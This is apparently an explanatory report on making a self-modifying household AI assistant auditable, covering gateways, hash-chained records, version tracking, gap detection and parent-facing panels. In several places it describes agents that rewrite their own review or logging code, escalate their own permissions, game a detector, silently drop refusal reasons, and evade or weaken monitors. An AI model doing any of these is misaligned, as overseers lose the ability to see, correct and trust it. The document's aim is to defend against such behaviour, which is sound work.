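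The gateway is also a good place to run the purchase check that refused the game at 18:42. In the harness, the check is code the assistant may rewrite, and the recorder can log a refusal only if the harness reports it. Moving the check to the gateway lets the same program refuse a purchase and record why, so the reason can't be lost when the assistant shortens its internal messages.

Some events never pass through a gateway, such as a model's decision to decline a request or the harness's choice of which notes to include. For these, the recorder depends on the assistant's own reports. Each entry should therefore include its source, for example "observed by the gateway" or "reported by the harness". In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, a finding about an agent similarly becomes a test case for later rule changes only if something else corroborates it.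 Otherwise the harness shows it to the agent as a trend and doesn't use it as evidence.

The family also has to trust the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder does not record actions that bypass its gateway. They propose remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies that the gateway is running a particular published program. An outsider could then check for a modified gateway without relying on the operator's word. They leave this to future work and warn that a stolen attestation key would defeat it. A family that trusts whoever set up the gateway can do without attestation.

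### A code version on every event

The recorder's code should change rarely, but the assistant's may change several times a day. If each event includes the code version that produced it, a reader can connect changes in the record with changes in the code.

Suppose the edit that shortened the assistant's internal text took effect on Thursday at 14:10. A parent who notices that some refusals have no reason can group that week's refusals by version:

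| Code version | In use | Refusals | With a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9c41… | Monday 08:00 to Thursday 14:10 | 104 | 104 |
| d2e8… | Thursday 14:10 to Sunday 20:00 | 98 | 0 |

The dates alone would have pointed to Thursday afternoon, but the shop's website or the language model might also have changed then. The version points to one edit, which somebody can read and reverse. Replaying the same requests on the old version would test whether that edit was the cause.

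The assistant shouldn't supply its own version number, because an edit could change the code without changing the number, and two different programs would then share a label. A small launcher outside the assistant's control should compute a hash of the code each time it starts the assistant and send the hash directly to the recorder. Many projects keep their code in Git, a system that saves every version of a set of files. The identifier of a Git commit already depends on the contents of all the saved files and on the previous commit, so a project's history is a kind of hash chain.

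A commit identifier doesn't cover everything that affects behaviour, though. Developers usually keep settings and passwords out of Git, so the settings need their own hash. Working memory changes too often to belong in Git either. For the model, the recorder can save only the name returned with each response. The assistant can also load a new tool while running, after the launcher has computed the hash, so the launcher should either restart the assistant for every new tool or compute a new hash each time.

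Each code change also needs its own event, written before the new version starts, with the old hash, the new hash, the changed lines and the name of whoever approved them. The recorder can then check the version on each incoming event against the earlier change events. If none of them introduced that version, somebody has changed the code by another route. Returning to an older version should also leave a change event, because otherwise the record would show the old version running again with no explanation.

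Zhao uses such identifiers to test the claim that a deployed agent is the one its makers documented. The checker compares the versions of the model, the tools and each control listed in the run record with those in force. To test the claim that an agent follows a policy, the checker needs the text and version of the policy that applied, and it returns "undecidable" if a necessary field is missing. The same standard is useful for a family. If nobody saved which version of the €50 rule applied in March, the record can't show whether the assistant obeyed it, even if every purchase looks reasonable.

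*The Log is the Agent* (2026) makes the agent's rules and behaviours part of the logged state, so every self-modification is automatically logged as an event. Somebody could replay a run as it was before a change and see exactly where the behaviour diverged afterwards. The paper presents this as a possible use of its design and doesn't test it on a self-improving agent.

### How Ouroboros reviews its own changes

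Razzhigaev and colleagues built Ouroboros, a self-editing agent that applies many of these ideas. Its longest documented deployment, called Hope, has talked with people by web chat, voice, email and other channels since February 2026. People can suggest changes or complain about faults, but the agent decides which changes to make.

A launcher and a supervisor start the agent, watch its processes and can stop them. The agent's repository holds its tools, prompts, main loop and user interface, and the agent can rewrite these. The owner limits these edits by choosing a mode. "Light" mode blocks edits to the repository, "advanced" mode allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the system, and "pro" mode also allows edits to the protected files if they pass review.

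A proposed change then goes through these steps:

1. Ordinary code runs basic checks, for example on file sizes and version numbers.
2. The system computes a fingerprint of the proposed change.
3. A panel of several language models reviews it against a written constitution, a set of principles that the harness loads in full for every task. If too few reviewers respond, the change can't receive a clean pass.
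4. The system computes the fingerprint again and aborts if it differs.
5. The change becomes a commit, and later tasks run on the new code.

The second fingerprint ensures that the change that takes effect is the one the panel reviewed. Without it, the agent could keep editing while the reviewers read, and their approval would apply to lines that no longer existed. Any new edit also cancels earlier approvals.

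The panel can block a change in every configuration. In "max" mode, another reviewer reads the whole repository to see how the change fits, a step that "low" mode skips. Because the owner picks the mode, the evidence saved with each change includes it. The evidence also includes the choice of model, which Razzhigaev and colleagues treat as an audited setting.

The operator assigns tasks and chooses models through an authenticated channel separate from public conversation. The agent also cannot control the spending limit. When the operator sends the stop command, the supervisor acts on it before the agent handles the message and ends all the agent's processes, so the agent cannot interpret the command or argue with it.

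The separation is less complete than this outline suggests, because the review logic is in the repository that the agent can rewrite. The panel and the protected files therefore have to guard the code that runs the panel. In one of the two fixes that Razzhigaev and colleagues describe in detail, the agent's deep self-reviews kept failing because the material was too long for the model. The agent traced the fault and replaced the code that assembles the material, so that it now favours files with many connections to others. The repair was sensible and passed review, but it meant that the agent had rewritten the code that decides what its reviewer reads. A small logging program that few other files use might rank low under the new rule.

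The project's notes illustrate the value of separate user accounts. In an early version, Razzhigaev and colleagues kept the supervisor and the code that dispatches events in the same repository as the agent. By April 2026, the desktop version had a launcher that they call immutable, but it stored its logs in a folder next to the agent's repository. That month, they used a series of checks inside the program to block a way for the agent to raise its own permission level, which it had demonstrated during a video task. They list forgery by software under the same user account as a remaining risk. They planned to move the owner's settings to a place where the operating system itself would contain the agent. The August paper describes an ordered log of all messages but not which account writes it.

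### What the review figures mean

Hope had 1,085 self-modification commits in 161 days, or nearly seven a day, and the agent wrote 94.2% of commits. Reviewers considered 1,522 attempted self-edits, and the recent block rate was 63.5%.

The 63.5% block rate shows that the panel wasn't simply approving everything. It doesn't show how good the decisions were, because Razzhigaev and colleagues don't report how many blocked changes were faulty or how many faulty ones got through. The agent may also have revised and resubmitted blocked changes, so one change could account for several blocks. If all the commits came from reviewed attempts, the rate can't apply to the whole period, because only about 556 of the 1,522 attempts would have passed, roughly half the number of commits. Either the panel blocked a smaller share of attempts in earlier months or the two counts cover different things.

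All of these figures come from the developers, partly from the deployment's public feed and partly from an export of its internal data. The figures describe one agent with one history, and another copy might have developed differently. Razzhigaev and colleagues say that no recorded episode shows the agent resisting shutdown, which is reassuring as far as the records go. They also warn that their reviewers, as language models, can share blind spots with the agent. If the agent's model fails to flag a dropped field as important, a similar model on the panel may fail to flag it too.

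*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that no record use "verified" on its own. The record should name the validator, the evidence used, how separate the validator is from the agent, and when the check stops. If full independence isn't possible, the record should state which assumptions the validator and agent share. For the household, "approved by three models that read only the changed lines, two of them from the same company as the assistant's own model" would be more useful than "review passed".

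Even good reviewers can miss damage that builds up over several changes. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a self-editing system that rejected any edit that broke a task it had already solved. On one benchmark, five edits of the same type passed while small harmful interactions accumulated. The sixth caused a visible drop of 14.0%, although no single edit had violated the rule. A record could deteriorate in the same way if one edit shortened the reasons for refusals, the next merged similar errors and a third rounded the times. The family should therefore compare the current code with the last version a person examined, as well as with the immediately preceding version.

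At Hope's pace, there would be about 200 changes a month, and nobody in the family will read them all. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) proposes requiring human approval only for changes that affect permissions, network access, passwords, deployment or the rules for human review. This household should also require it for any change to what the assistant reports to the recorder. The launcher can identify these changes by the files they modify and hold them until a parent approves. Other changes, such as a new way of phrasing reminders, need only the panel's approval.

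## Finding events that were never recorded

Suppose the assistant unlocks the front door at 21:14 and no entry reaches the recorder. The hash chain will still verify, because it protects only what the recorder wrote. This is why Bindschaedler and colleagues leave completeness out of the Flight Recorder's goals. Its log can show that an epoch is missing, but not that an event was left out of every epoch, so the family has to look for such events in other ways.

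### Ordinary reasons for gaps

Most gaps probably have ordinary causes. A crash can destroy entries that the recorder was still holding in memory. A full disk can stop new entries while the assistant keeps running. Someone might copy a monitoring tool's settings, including one that keeps only one in ten routine events. The kitchen microphone might report over Wi-Fi by a method that doesn't resend lost messages.

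If the assistant writes its own tool to contact the electricity meter directly, none of the existing logging code runs. New tools appear quickly outside the home too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The paper applies an old security principle called complete mediation, which means checking every attempted action at the moment of use. A gateway that does this can also log each action, whichever tool made the request.

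Nian and colleagues measure missing events and missing detail separately. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is whether the record keeps enough fields to reconstruct them. A database call logged without its query counts towards coverage but is of little use.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents, had a fault of this kind in 2025. It sometimes read a file without the audit log showing it, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. To trigger the fault, a user only had to ask Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that the log recorded the event but not the file's name. Microsoft reportedly fixed the fault on 17 August 2025 and chose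 not to notify customers, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. A company that only counted Copilot's log entries would have found nothing wrong, so a completeness check should also look for empty fields.

### Sequence numbers and "still running" messages

Numbering events is the simplest check. If the entry after 48,213 is 48,216, two are missing. But if the recorder numbers events as they arrive, a message lost on the Wi-Fi leaves no gap, so each source needs to number its own events before sending them. If the kitchen microphone's reports arrive as 5,101, 5,102 and 5,104, number 5,103 was lost on the way. The assistant also shouldn't be able to edit the code that does the numbering, because a rewritten harness could discard an event and then number the rest.

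If the newest event is lost, the loss stays hidden until a later event arrives. The entry count in the grandmother's messages limits this problem. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a way to check providers' promises about their agents. The software it describes attempts a similar checkpoint after a set number of new records or when the oldest waiting record reaches a set age, so records don't wait indefinitely when few new ones arrive. The software captures tool calls through connection points in existing agent frameworks and can check only what those connection points expose.

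If the log has no entries between 02:00 and 03:00, the family may have been asleep, or the recorder may have stopped. A reader can tell which if the recorder regularly writes a "still running" message. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in cloud accounts, delivers a summary file every hour even when there was no activity, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. The household's recorder could write its message every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and each source could send one with its latest sequence number.

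A timer can keep sending these messages after the disk has filled up, so the recorder should write each message to the record and read it back before sending it on. Something outside the house also has to detect when the messages stop, since a computer that has failed can't raise an alarm. The grandmother's phone could raise one whenever the hourly fingerprint is late.

Links between entries can show which one is missing, as long as part of the sequence survives. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the records of one workflow share a correlation identifier, so an auditor can follow the sequence and find the absent step. For the household, an approval and a shop charge with no order between them would point to a missing order entry.

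*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses similar identifiers to compare OpenClaw's log files with its session transcripts. It treats a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. Such a call can also be missing for other reasons, since SWE-agent dropped tool calls from its records without any tampering.

### Planted test events

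A parent can also create events on purpose and check whether they appear in the record. A small program on the mother's phone might send the assistant harmless requests at random times, keep its own list of them, and compare the list with the record each week.

If the system loses 2% of events at random, each planted event has a 98% chance of arriving. The chance that all 100 arrive is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

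The family would therefore miss this fault about 13% of the time, or less than 5% of the time with 149 planted events. Smaller losses are much harder to find. If the system loses one event in a thousand, or about two a day here, the family would need roughly 3,000 planted events for a 95% chance of seeing even one loss. Even if all 100 planted events are recorded, the system could still be losing nearly 3% of events at random, or up to 60 a day.

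The calculation assumes that every event is equally likely to disappear, independently of the others. That assumption fails if an edited error handler drops every failed purchase and nothing else, because all 100 planted timer requests will still reach the log. The tests should cover each kind of event that matters, including refusals and failures. A test purchase that the €50 rule is certain to stop would cover one of these cases without buying anything.

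Losses also come in bursts. A recorder that is off for 29 minutes every night misses 2% of the day, but it will still record all of 100 events planted in the afternoon. If those events were spread evenly over 24 hours, about two would fall in the nightly gap.

If the assistant can recognise the tests, it could report them and deliberately leave out something else, which would make the calculation useless. The planted requests should therefore carry no label and take the same route as real ones. The mother's list also lets the panel exclude these requests from the refusal rate later.

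### Counts kept by others

Even unbroken sequence numbers can't prove that every event was recorded. Zhao shows this with two possible histories that leave identical records. In household terms, the assistant places one approved order on Friday in the first history, and in the second it also places an unapproved order that it doesn't log. Any check based only on the assistant's log must produce the same result for both histories, so the answer "a parent approved every order" would be wrong for the second.

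Disproving the claim is easier. It takes only one order on the shop's list that has no match in a complete log of approvals, even if other records are missing. This assumes the list and the log are accurate and the assistant can't alter either.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against an outside record. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether records were faithful accounts of what had happened. The first flagged seven of 14 records that were missing a model's reply, and five of 13 honest records. The second flagged eight of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither could reliably tell a record with an omission from a complete one.

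Several outsiders already count some of what the household assistant does.

| Who keeps the count | What it covers | A harmless reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Calls to the language model | Its day starts at midnight in another time zone |
| Network gateway | Connections to outside services | One order needs several connections |
| Door lock | Movements of the bolt | Somebody used a key |
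| Grocery shop | Orders and charges | A parent ordered on the website |

Suppose the provider lists 1,240 calls for one weekend and the record holds 1,228. In this example the family hasn't yet moved the provider's password into the gateway, so the harness calls the model itself and reports each call to the recorder. A parent could trace the twelve as follows:

1. Make both lists cover exactly the same hours.
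2. Match the calls by the identifier that the provider returns with each response, allowing only one entry per call. Here 1,228 match and twelve appear only on the provider's list.
3. Sort the twelve by time and compare them with the launcher's log, recent code changes and the router's connections.

| Missing calls | What the comparison shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A recorded call of the same length follows each within seconds | The retry routine logs only its last attempt |
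| 4 | All fall between 02:10 and 02:13 on Sunday | The launcher was restarting the recorder |
| 2 | Both follow the installation of a recipe tool | The tool calls the model itself and has no logging |
| 1 | The router shows no connection from the house | Unknown; somebody else may have the password |

The last call is a reason to replace the password at once. If only the gateway had the new password, the recipe tool would also have to make its calls through the gateway, which logs them.

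Matching individual calls is better than comparing totals. If the record lacked 15 calls but also held 3 that the provider never received, the totals would differ by only 12. When the provider supplies only totals, such as those on its bill, hourly figures can narrow the search to particular hours.

Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison with a ledger outside the harness that logged model traffic, processes and file changes. On 115 altered records from runs not used to write the rules, the comparison found 43 of 44 omissions. The reverse check, for entries with no counterpart in the ledger, found 38 of 43 fabrications. With only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, the checks also wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records, mostly because of a final tool output that the harness never sends back to the model. Further exceptions cut this to one, but the researchers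 wrote some of those exceptions after seeing the records.

A later test gives better evidence because all the rules were fixed beforehand. The ledger revealed 29 of 30 omissions, and the check for unsupported entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions flagged 15 of those 84 records, but SWE-agent really had dropped calls in them.

The researchers also retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls from this later test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This is good evidence that nobody had altered the ledger. But they looked up the copies by identifier, which wouldn't reveal a call that was never recorded in the ledger. To prevent unrecorded calls, they blocked every network route except the one through the logger.

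This method can't close every gap in a home's records. A timer or a spoken answer may leave no record with any outside party, and adding a second microphone to catch them would create a privacy problem. Zhao recommends that a second record hold only the fields needed for the check. For the door, the time and direction of each bolt movement would be enough.

### Writing before acting

The gateway writes one entry before each action and another after it, so an interrupted action leaves a first entry without a second. Databases have long used write-ahead logs in a similar way, recording each change before making it. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents at Meta. Its system durably stores each intended action and the decision to allow it before a separate program carries out the action and logs the result.

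For the front door, a power cut could strike at three points:

| When the power fails | What the record contains | State of the door |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first entry | No entry for the action | Still locked |
| After the first entry, before the command | An intention without a result | Still locked |
| After the command, before the second entry | An intention without a result | Possibly unlocked |

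The last two cases look identical in the record. When power returns, the gateway should read the bolt sensor and add an entry such as "interrupted at 21:14; bolt found open at 21:19". It shouldn't fill in the missing result as if it had recorded the door opening at 21:14.

Repeating an interrupted action can do harm. If the shop accepted the grocery order just before the power failed, sending it again could bring a second delivery. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore aim to execute each action at most once. After a restart, the program that carries out actions writes a special entry, and the model then proposes steps to inspect and repair the situation, subject to the usual checks. In *L3M*, too, a crash can leave the outside service to reconcile a call or retry it safely. The household could send a unique order number with each request so that the shop can recognise a repeat.

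The system has to write the first entry to disk, not just hold it in memory, before sending the command. This usually adds little delay compared with the time a model takes to reply. In one 30-second task, LogAct wrote about 80 KB, of which 70 KB was the agent's standing instructions, and most of the 30 seconds was spent waiting for the model.

### Stopping or continuing when recording fails

A system that logs each action before taking it needs a way to respond when the disk is full and it can't save the entry. CSF Tools' *AU-5*, which reproduces a US government security control, lists full shutdown, partial shutdown and a limited mode of operation as possible responses when no other way to log is available.

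When Vault, a program that companies use to store passwords and keys, has several logging destinations active, it completes a request only if at least one of them writes the entry, according to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*. But if any destination hangs instead of reporting an error, all requests wait. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* gives a network outage as one possible cause. A second destination therefore helps with a hang only if the system can give up on the one that doesn't respond.

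If recording fails at 22:30 and somebody on the stairs asks for the lights, the assistant should turn them on, warn the family that recording has failed, and report the action later if it can. Refusing could cause a fall, while a missing entry about a lamp would hardly matter.

Suppose somebody asks the assistant to unlock the front door while recording is down. If it does, the family could be unable to find out who let a stranger in, and anyone who wants to enter without a trace has a reason to break the recorder first. The gateway should refuse, give the reason and alert a parent. A full disk could then leave a child outside in the rain, so the family needs an ordinary key, and the door must always open by hand from the inside.

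A small backup log would make such refusals rare. The gateway could reserve space for a few hundred short entries and use it only for doors, purchases and code changes. The rule that decides which actions stop must also stay in the gateway, where the assistant can't edit it.

When recording resumes, the recorder should add an entry with the start, end and cause of the gap, and label any events recovered from other sources as late. Zhao describes a company that loses an hour of its approval log while moving storage. It is then impossible to tell whether an email from that hour had approval, and Zhao would report the lost log as a separate fault. The family should treat a purchase made during a gap in the same way. The missing approval record does not prove that the assistant broke the €50 rule, but a third gap in a month, if it covers a purchase, would justify checking the shop's list and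 the recent code changes.

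## The web panel: showing what the system can do and what has changed

When the front door unlocks at 21:14, the event passes through several programs before the web panel shows it on the mother's phone, and any of them can leave something out.

### From event to screen

| Step | What happens to the door event | What this step can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The gateway writes an entry | Events that no logging code covers |
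| Storage | The recorder keeps the entry and copies it to the panel's database | Old entries, or entries the copying program missed |
| Aggregation | A program adds one to the day's count | The time, the speaker and the reason |
| Display | The page shows "Front door: 7 unlockings today" | Anything that changed since the page loaded |
| Alert | A rule decides whether to message a parent | Events that match no rule, and messages nobody opens |

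The panel keeps its own copy of the record in a separate database, because adding up a year's entries whenever somebody opens the page would be slow. The copy can therefore be wrong while the record is intact. Some platforms keep too little to display. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Agentverse, a service that hosts agents, kept only a rolling window of recent log lines and had no searchable history, cost tracking or alerts for unusual behaviour. A family using it couldn't look up what its assistant had done months earlier.

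Aggregation works only if events use the same fields and labels. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares the ad hoc records that developers build on monitoring platforms to customer addresses kept in free-text notes. If one version of the assistant labels a blocked purchase "denied" and the next labels it "blocked", the panel will show a drop in denials even if the number of blocked purchases stays the same.

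The panel can also be out of date. If the copying program stopped at 19:00, the panel would still show at 21:20 that the door was locked. It should therefore display the time of the newest entry it has received. Each total should link to the entries behind it, so that a parent who taps "7 unlockings" can see that one of them had no spoken request.

### Permitted, tested and done

If a parent asks whether the assistant can order groceries, "can" might mean that it has permission, has passed a test, or has done so before. The panel should keep a separate list for each meaning.

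| Ability | Permitted | Tested | Done this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the front door | On a spoken request | 20 of 20 trials, version 9c41… | 212 times |
| Order groceries | Up to €50 without a parent | 18 of 20 trials, version 9c41… | 61 orders |
| Send email | Yes | Never | Never |
| Read the electricity meter | No rule covers it | Never | 14 times |

The last row is the most useful here, because a single list of "abilities" would not show that nobody approved or tested the meter tool.

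The permitted list should come from the gateway's rules and passwords, and it should describe what each rule allows in practice, because a rule that looks narrow can be very broad. For example, users of Anthropic's programming assistant can write rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 5% of users have rules that allow any command, and another 43% have rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad.

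A test result needs a date, a code version and the number of trials. Even after 20 successes in 20 trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 14%, at 95% confidence.

The list of things done comes from the record. *AI Trust OS* (2026) argues that such records give a more complete and current inventory than any register people maintain by hand, although the inventory still omits whatever the recorder missed. An assistant with a short list may still be capable of more. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

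One code change can move any of these lists while the other two stay still:

- The assistant installs an email tool that the rules already allow. The permitted list gains an entry, but nobody has tested the tool and the assistant hasn't used it.
- It rewrites its ordering routine, and the test score falls from 18 to 13 out of 20. Its permissions and past orders are the same as before.
- It edits its standing instructions and starts lowering the heating at night. It already had permission, and the heating tool still passes its tests, but the record now contains actions of a new kind.

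A harder case arises when the rules change after the code does. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks for permission before every protected action. An edit meant to save money makes it store the answer and check again only when its access token, a digital pass, gets a new version number. The edited agent passes all the original tests. Later, the service introduces delegated permission, which somebody further up the chain can withdraw without changing that number. After such a withdrawal, the agent keeps acting without permission, and a panel with the old test results would still show a perfect score.

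The researchers ran 48 histories of self-editing in which the rules changed partway through. Selecting programs by their old scores kept an unsafe one in 22 histories, although each of those archives also held a correct alternative. When selection used scores updated under the new rules, the original tests found no unsafe programs among those kept, but separately written tests found three. All 22 failures involved one editing model, so the rate may not carry over to others. The panel should still mark a test result as out of date whenever the code or the rules change.

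### What to show about a self-modification

A list of edited files would mean little to most parents. Here is a fuller view of the earlier edit that shortened the assistant's internal messages. The test scores are invented.

| Item | Entry for Thursday, 14:10 |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Save money on model calls |
| Difference in code | 3 files, 12 lines added and 41 removed, with a link to the lines |
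| Sensitive files | One changes what the assistant reports to the recorder |
| New tools and permissions | None |
| Tests before and after | 58 of 60, then 58 of 60, on the same tests |
| Refusals with a reason, before and after | 104 of 104, then 0 of 98 |
| Approved by | Three model reviewers, no parent |
| Version to return to | 9c41… |

The edit would look harmless from the test scores alone, since none of the 60 tests checked for reasons. The damage appears only in the comparison of real refusals, which the panel can add a few days later. The assistant wrote the stated purpose, so the panel should label it as the assistant's account and take its other information from the launcher, the tests and the record.

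The tests must also be the same before and after, so the assistant must not be able to edit them.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a programming agent that edits its own code and has a web interface for watching it work. In each round, the system tests the current version and stores the results in an archive. The best version so far then studies the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it.

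The interface opens in a browser on the user's computer. It shows the events and a tree of which sub-agent called which, according to *self_improving_coding_agent*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's documentation. The user can click an event for details, collapse a sub-agent's activity and read messages from the overseer.

The overseer is a language model that runs alongside the agent. The harness calls it every 30 seconds by default and also on key events. It receives the tree of calls and the stream of messages and tool results, with long passages cut, and judges whether the agent is making progress, looping or straying from its task. It can send the agent a message or cancel its work, but its instructions require at least one warning before a cancellation. In one sample judgement, the overseer cancels a sub-agent that kept looping while trying to install a program, and advises the calling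 agent to give clearer instructions next time.

The overseer's scheduled checks suit long tasks that go wrong over several minutes. They would be weak protection for a door, because the agent doesn't wait for the overseer's judgement, and a command that takes one second would finish between two checks about 29 times in 30. Shortening the text can also remove the details needed to spot harm. In a published sample trace, itself abridged, a shell command appears only as the tool's name, a duration and "Success", so a harmful command would look like a harmless one.

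The per-version results are probably the most useful part for a panel. The table lists scores for five of the 16 versions on 50 real programming problems from SWE-bench Verified and on a test of finding where code defines a name.

| Version | Main change | Programming problems | Finding names | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting agent | 17% | 35% | 0.24 million |
| 9 | Tool that finds names by parsing code | 47% | 40% | 0.27 million |
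| 12 | Combined text search and parsing | 44% | 38% | 0.26 million |
| 13 | Shorter descriptions of edits, to save tokens | 27% | 40% | 0.29 million |
| 14 | Parsing of relevant sections only | 53% | 34% | 0.25 million |

Version 13 used more tokens and its main score fell by 17 points, but a list of descriptions without results would make it look as if it had reduced token use. Small differences in score mean less, because a score near 50% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 7 points. Version 14, for example, isn't clearly better than version 9.

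Version numbers can also mislead. Each new version starts from the best earlier one, judged partly on time and cost, so version 14 may not be based on version 13. A panel should name each version's parent and compare the two.

Ecosyste.ms lists the web server, the overseer and the benchmark code inside the agent's own folder. The stored results and the program that runs the loop are outside it. Robeyns and colleagues confirm that the agent could edit its oversight mechanisms. They don't describe any of the 14 changes they list as touching the overseer or the web interface, but nothing in this layout would have prevented such a change.

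They present observability, the ability to watch everything the system does, as a key safety measure. They consider it strong protection when the agent's weights stay fixed, because hiding messages in its reasoning would then be difficult, though not impossible. If the system also updated its weights, they write, observability alone would be "clearly inadequate". They don't explain why, but training could presumably teach a model to produce text that looks harmless to observers. They also suggest adding safety tests that each version must pass before it can edit the next.

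### What later systems have added

*SelfSearch* (2026) lets an agent modify its entire repository but records the agent's activity outside that repository. It stores each session's reasoning, tool actions and outcomes with the source code from before and after the change, so a reader can see both the edit and what the agent was doing when it made the edit.

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, adds a prediction. Each proposed edit comes with a manifest that states the evidence for it, the root cause of the problem and the tasks it should fix. A part of the system that the agent can't write to then does the following:

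1. It checks that the edit changes at most 12 files, all of them in the editable part.
2. It tests the old and new versions on two sets of tasks and rejects the edit if either score falls by more than 0.03.
3. It rejects the edit if the cost rises to more than 1.5 times its earlier level.
4. It holds any gain above 0.3 for a person to review.
5. It compares the predicted fixes with the results for each task.

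The fourth step is a sensible response to cases like the agent that earned a perfect score by removing its detector's markers. The fifth would give the family a simple measure of how far to trust the assistant's explanations, such as "7 of its last 20 predictions were right". But there is little evidence that this gate works, because Ganesan reports only one gated attempt to adopt a self-written set of lessons, which the system rejected on cost.

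*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel meant to make agent activity easier to read, with an activity feed, a timeline and a view of token use. Eight participants each answered questions about two agent runs, one in this panel and one in an older dashboard. They averaged 90 seconds per question and 93% accuracy with the new panel, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the old one. Part of the accuracy gap comes from one participant who scored 50% on the old dashboard. The participants also knew what they were looking for and had guidance on where to find it, whereas a parent has to notice a problem that nobody has asked about.

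### How many alerts are real

Suppose two of the household's 2,000 daily events are bad, for example an unauthorised purchase and an unlocking that nobody requested. An alert rule detects 90% of bad events and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. On an average day, it produces

- 0.90 × 2 = 1.8 real alerts
- 0.01 × 1,998 ≈ 20 false alerts

Only 1.8 of about 21.8 alerts (8%) are real, even though the rule sounds accurate, because there are 999 good events for every bad one. The next table shows which improvements would help.

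| Alert rule | Alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 21.8 | 8% |
| Detects every bad event | 22.0 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% of good events | 3.8 | 47% |
| Checks only 40 purchases, unlockings and code changes | 2.2 | 83% |

The share of alerts that are real rises a great deal with fewer false alarms but barely changes with better detection. The last row assumes that both bad events are among the 40, so the family would be choosing to ignore any harm elsewhere. For comparison, Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites early figures showing that Anthropic's automatic check on programming commands missed 17% of overreaching actions and wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary ones. At those rates, about 17% of the household's alerts would be real.

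A parent could instead read entries at random. The chance that 300 of the day's 2,000 events include at least one of the two bad ones is

1 − (1,700/2,000) × (1,699/1,999) ≈ 0.28

At ten seconds an entry, this would take 50 minutes, and 72% of the time it would find nothing. Random review is better at finding a recurring fault. If two bad events happened every day, a week of such reviews would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The family would do best to read all 40 consequential events and sample a few dozen of the rest.

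### Alerts the assistant writes for itself

The 90% detection rate may be too high if the assistant writes its own alert rules. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for three games, a simulated online service and a daily office report, with checks meant to detect when the programs' assumptions no longer held. The researchers then changed the environment and counted a failure when a program lost more than half its original score.

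The checks that OpenAI's Codex wrote missed between 52% and 89% of the failures in four of the five settings and caught all eight in the fifth. A one-line rule from outside the program, which raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number, missed 7% to 9% of failures in the three settings where the researchers compared it most closely. It gave false alarms on at most 5% of unchanged runs.

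Codex did much better when told that only its checks would call it back to fix a failure. With new programs, its misses fell from 69% to 6% in one game and from 95% to 0% for the office report. Three open models given the same information still missed 84% to 100%. The instruction is worth including, but a family shouldn't rely on it.

For the household, an outside rule could simply alert a parent when completed grocery orders fall below half the usual weekly number. Such an alert is useful because the failure is often easy to fix. Across three settings, once someone called on Codex, it fixed 161 of the 169 failures that had raised no alarm.

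### People who approve everything

An alert or approval request also has to reach somebody who reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must click "approve" many times stop looking closely at what they approve.

Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers, who used its programming assistant in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

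The company sells the product that contains this classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose may be more careful. In ordinary use, though, people approve 97% of requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the assistant presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may need more correction, but the difference suggests that people consider one meaningful decision more carefully than many small ones.

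The panel should therefore ask the parents rarely and group related changes into one request. At 22 alerts a day, the parents would receive more than 50 in less than three days. A parent could also plant a harmless alert once a month, like the planted test events, to see whether anybody responds.

### The panel as a security risk

A panel that shows when the house is empty and has a button to unlock the door is useful to a burglar. Many people leave such panels open. *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a scan in which the security company Intruder found chat histories and agent-management pages that required no login, often because the software didn't turn one on by default. Strangers could have changed some agents' workflows. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints required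 a login at the web connection.

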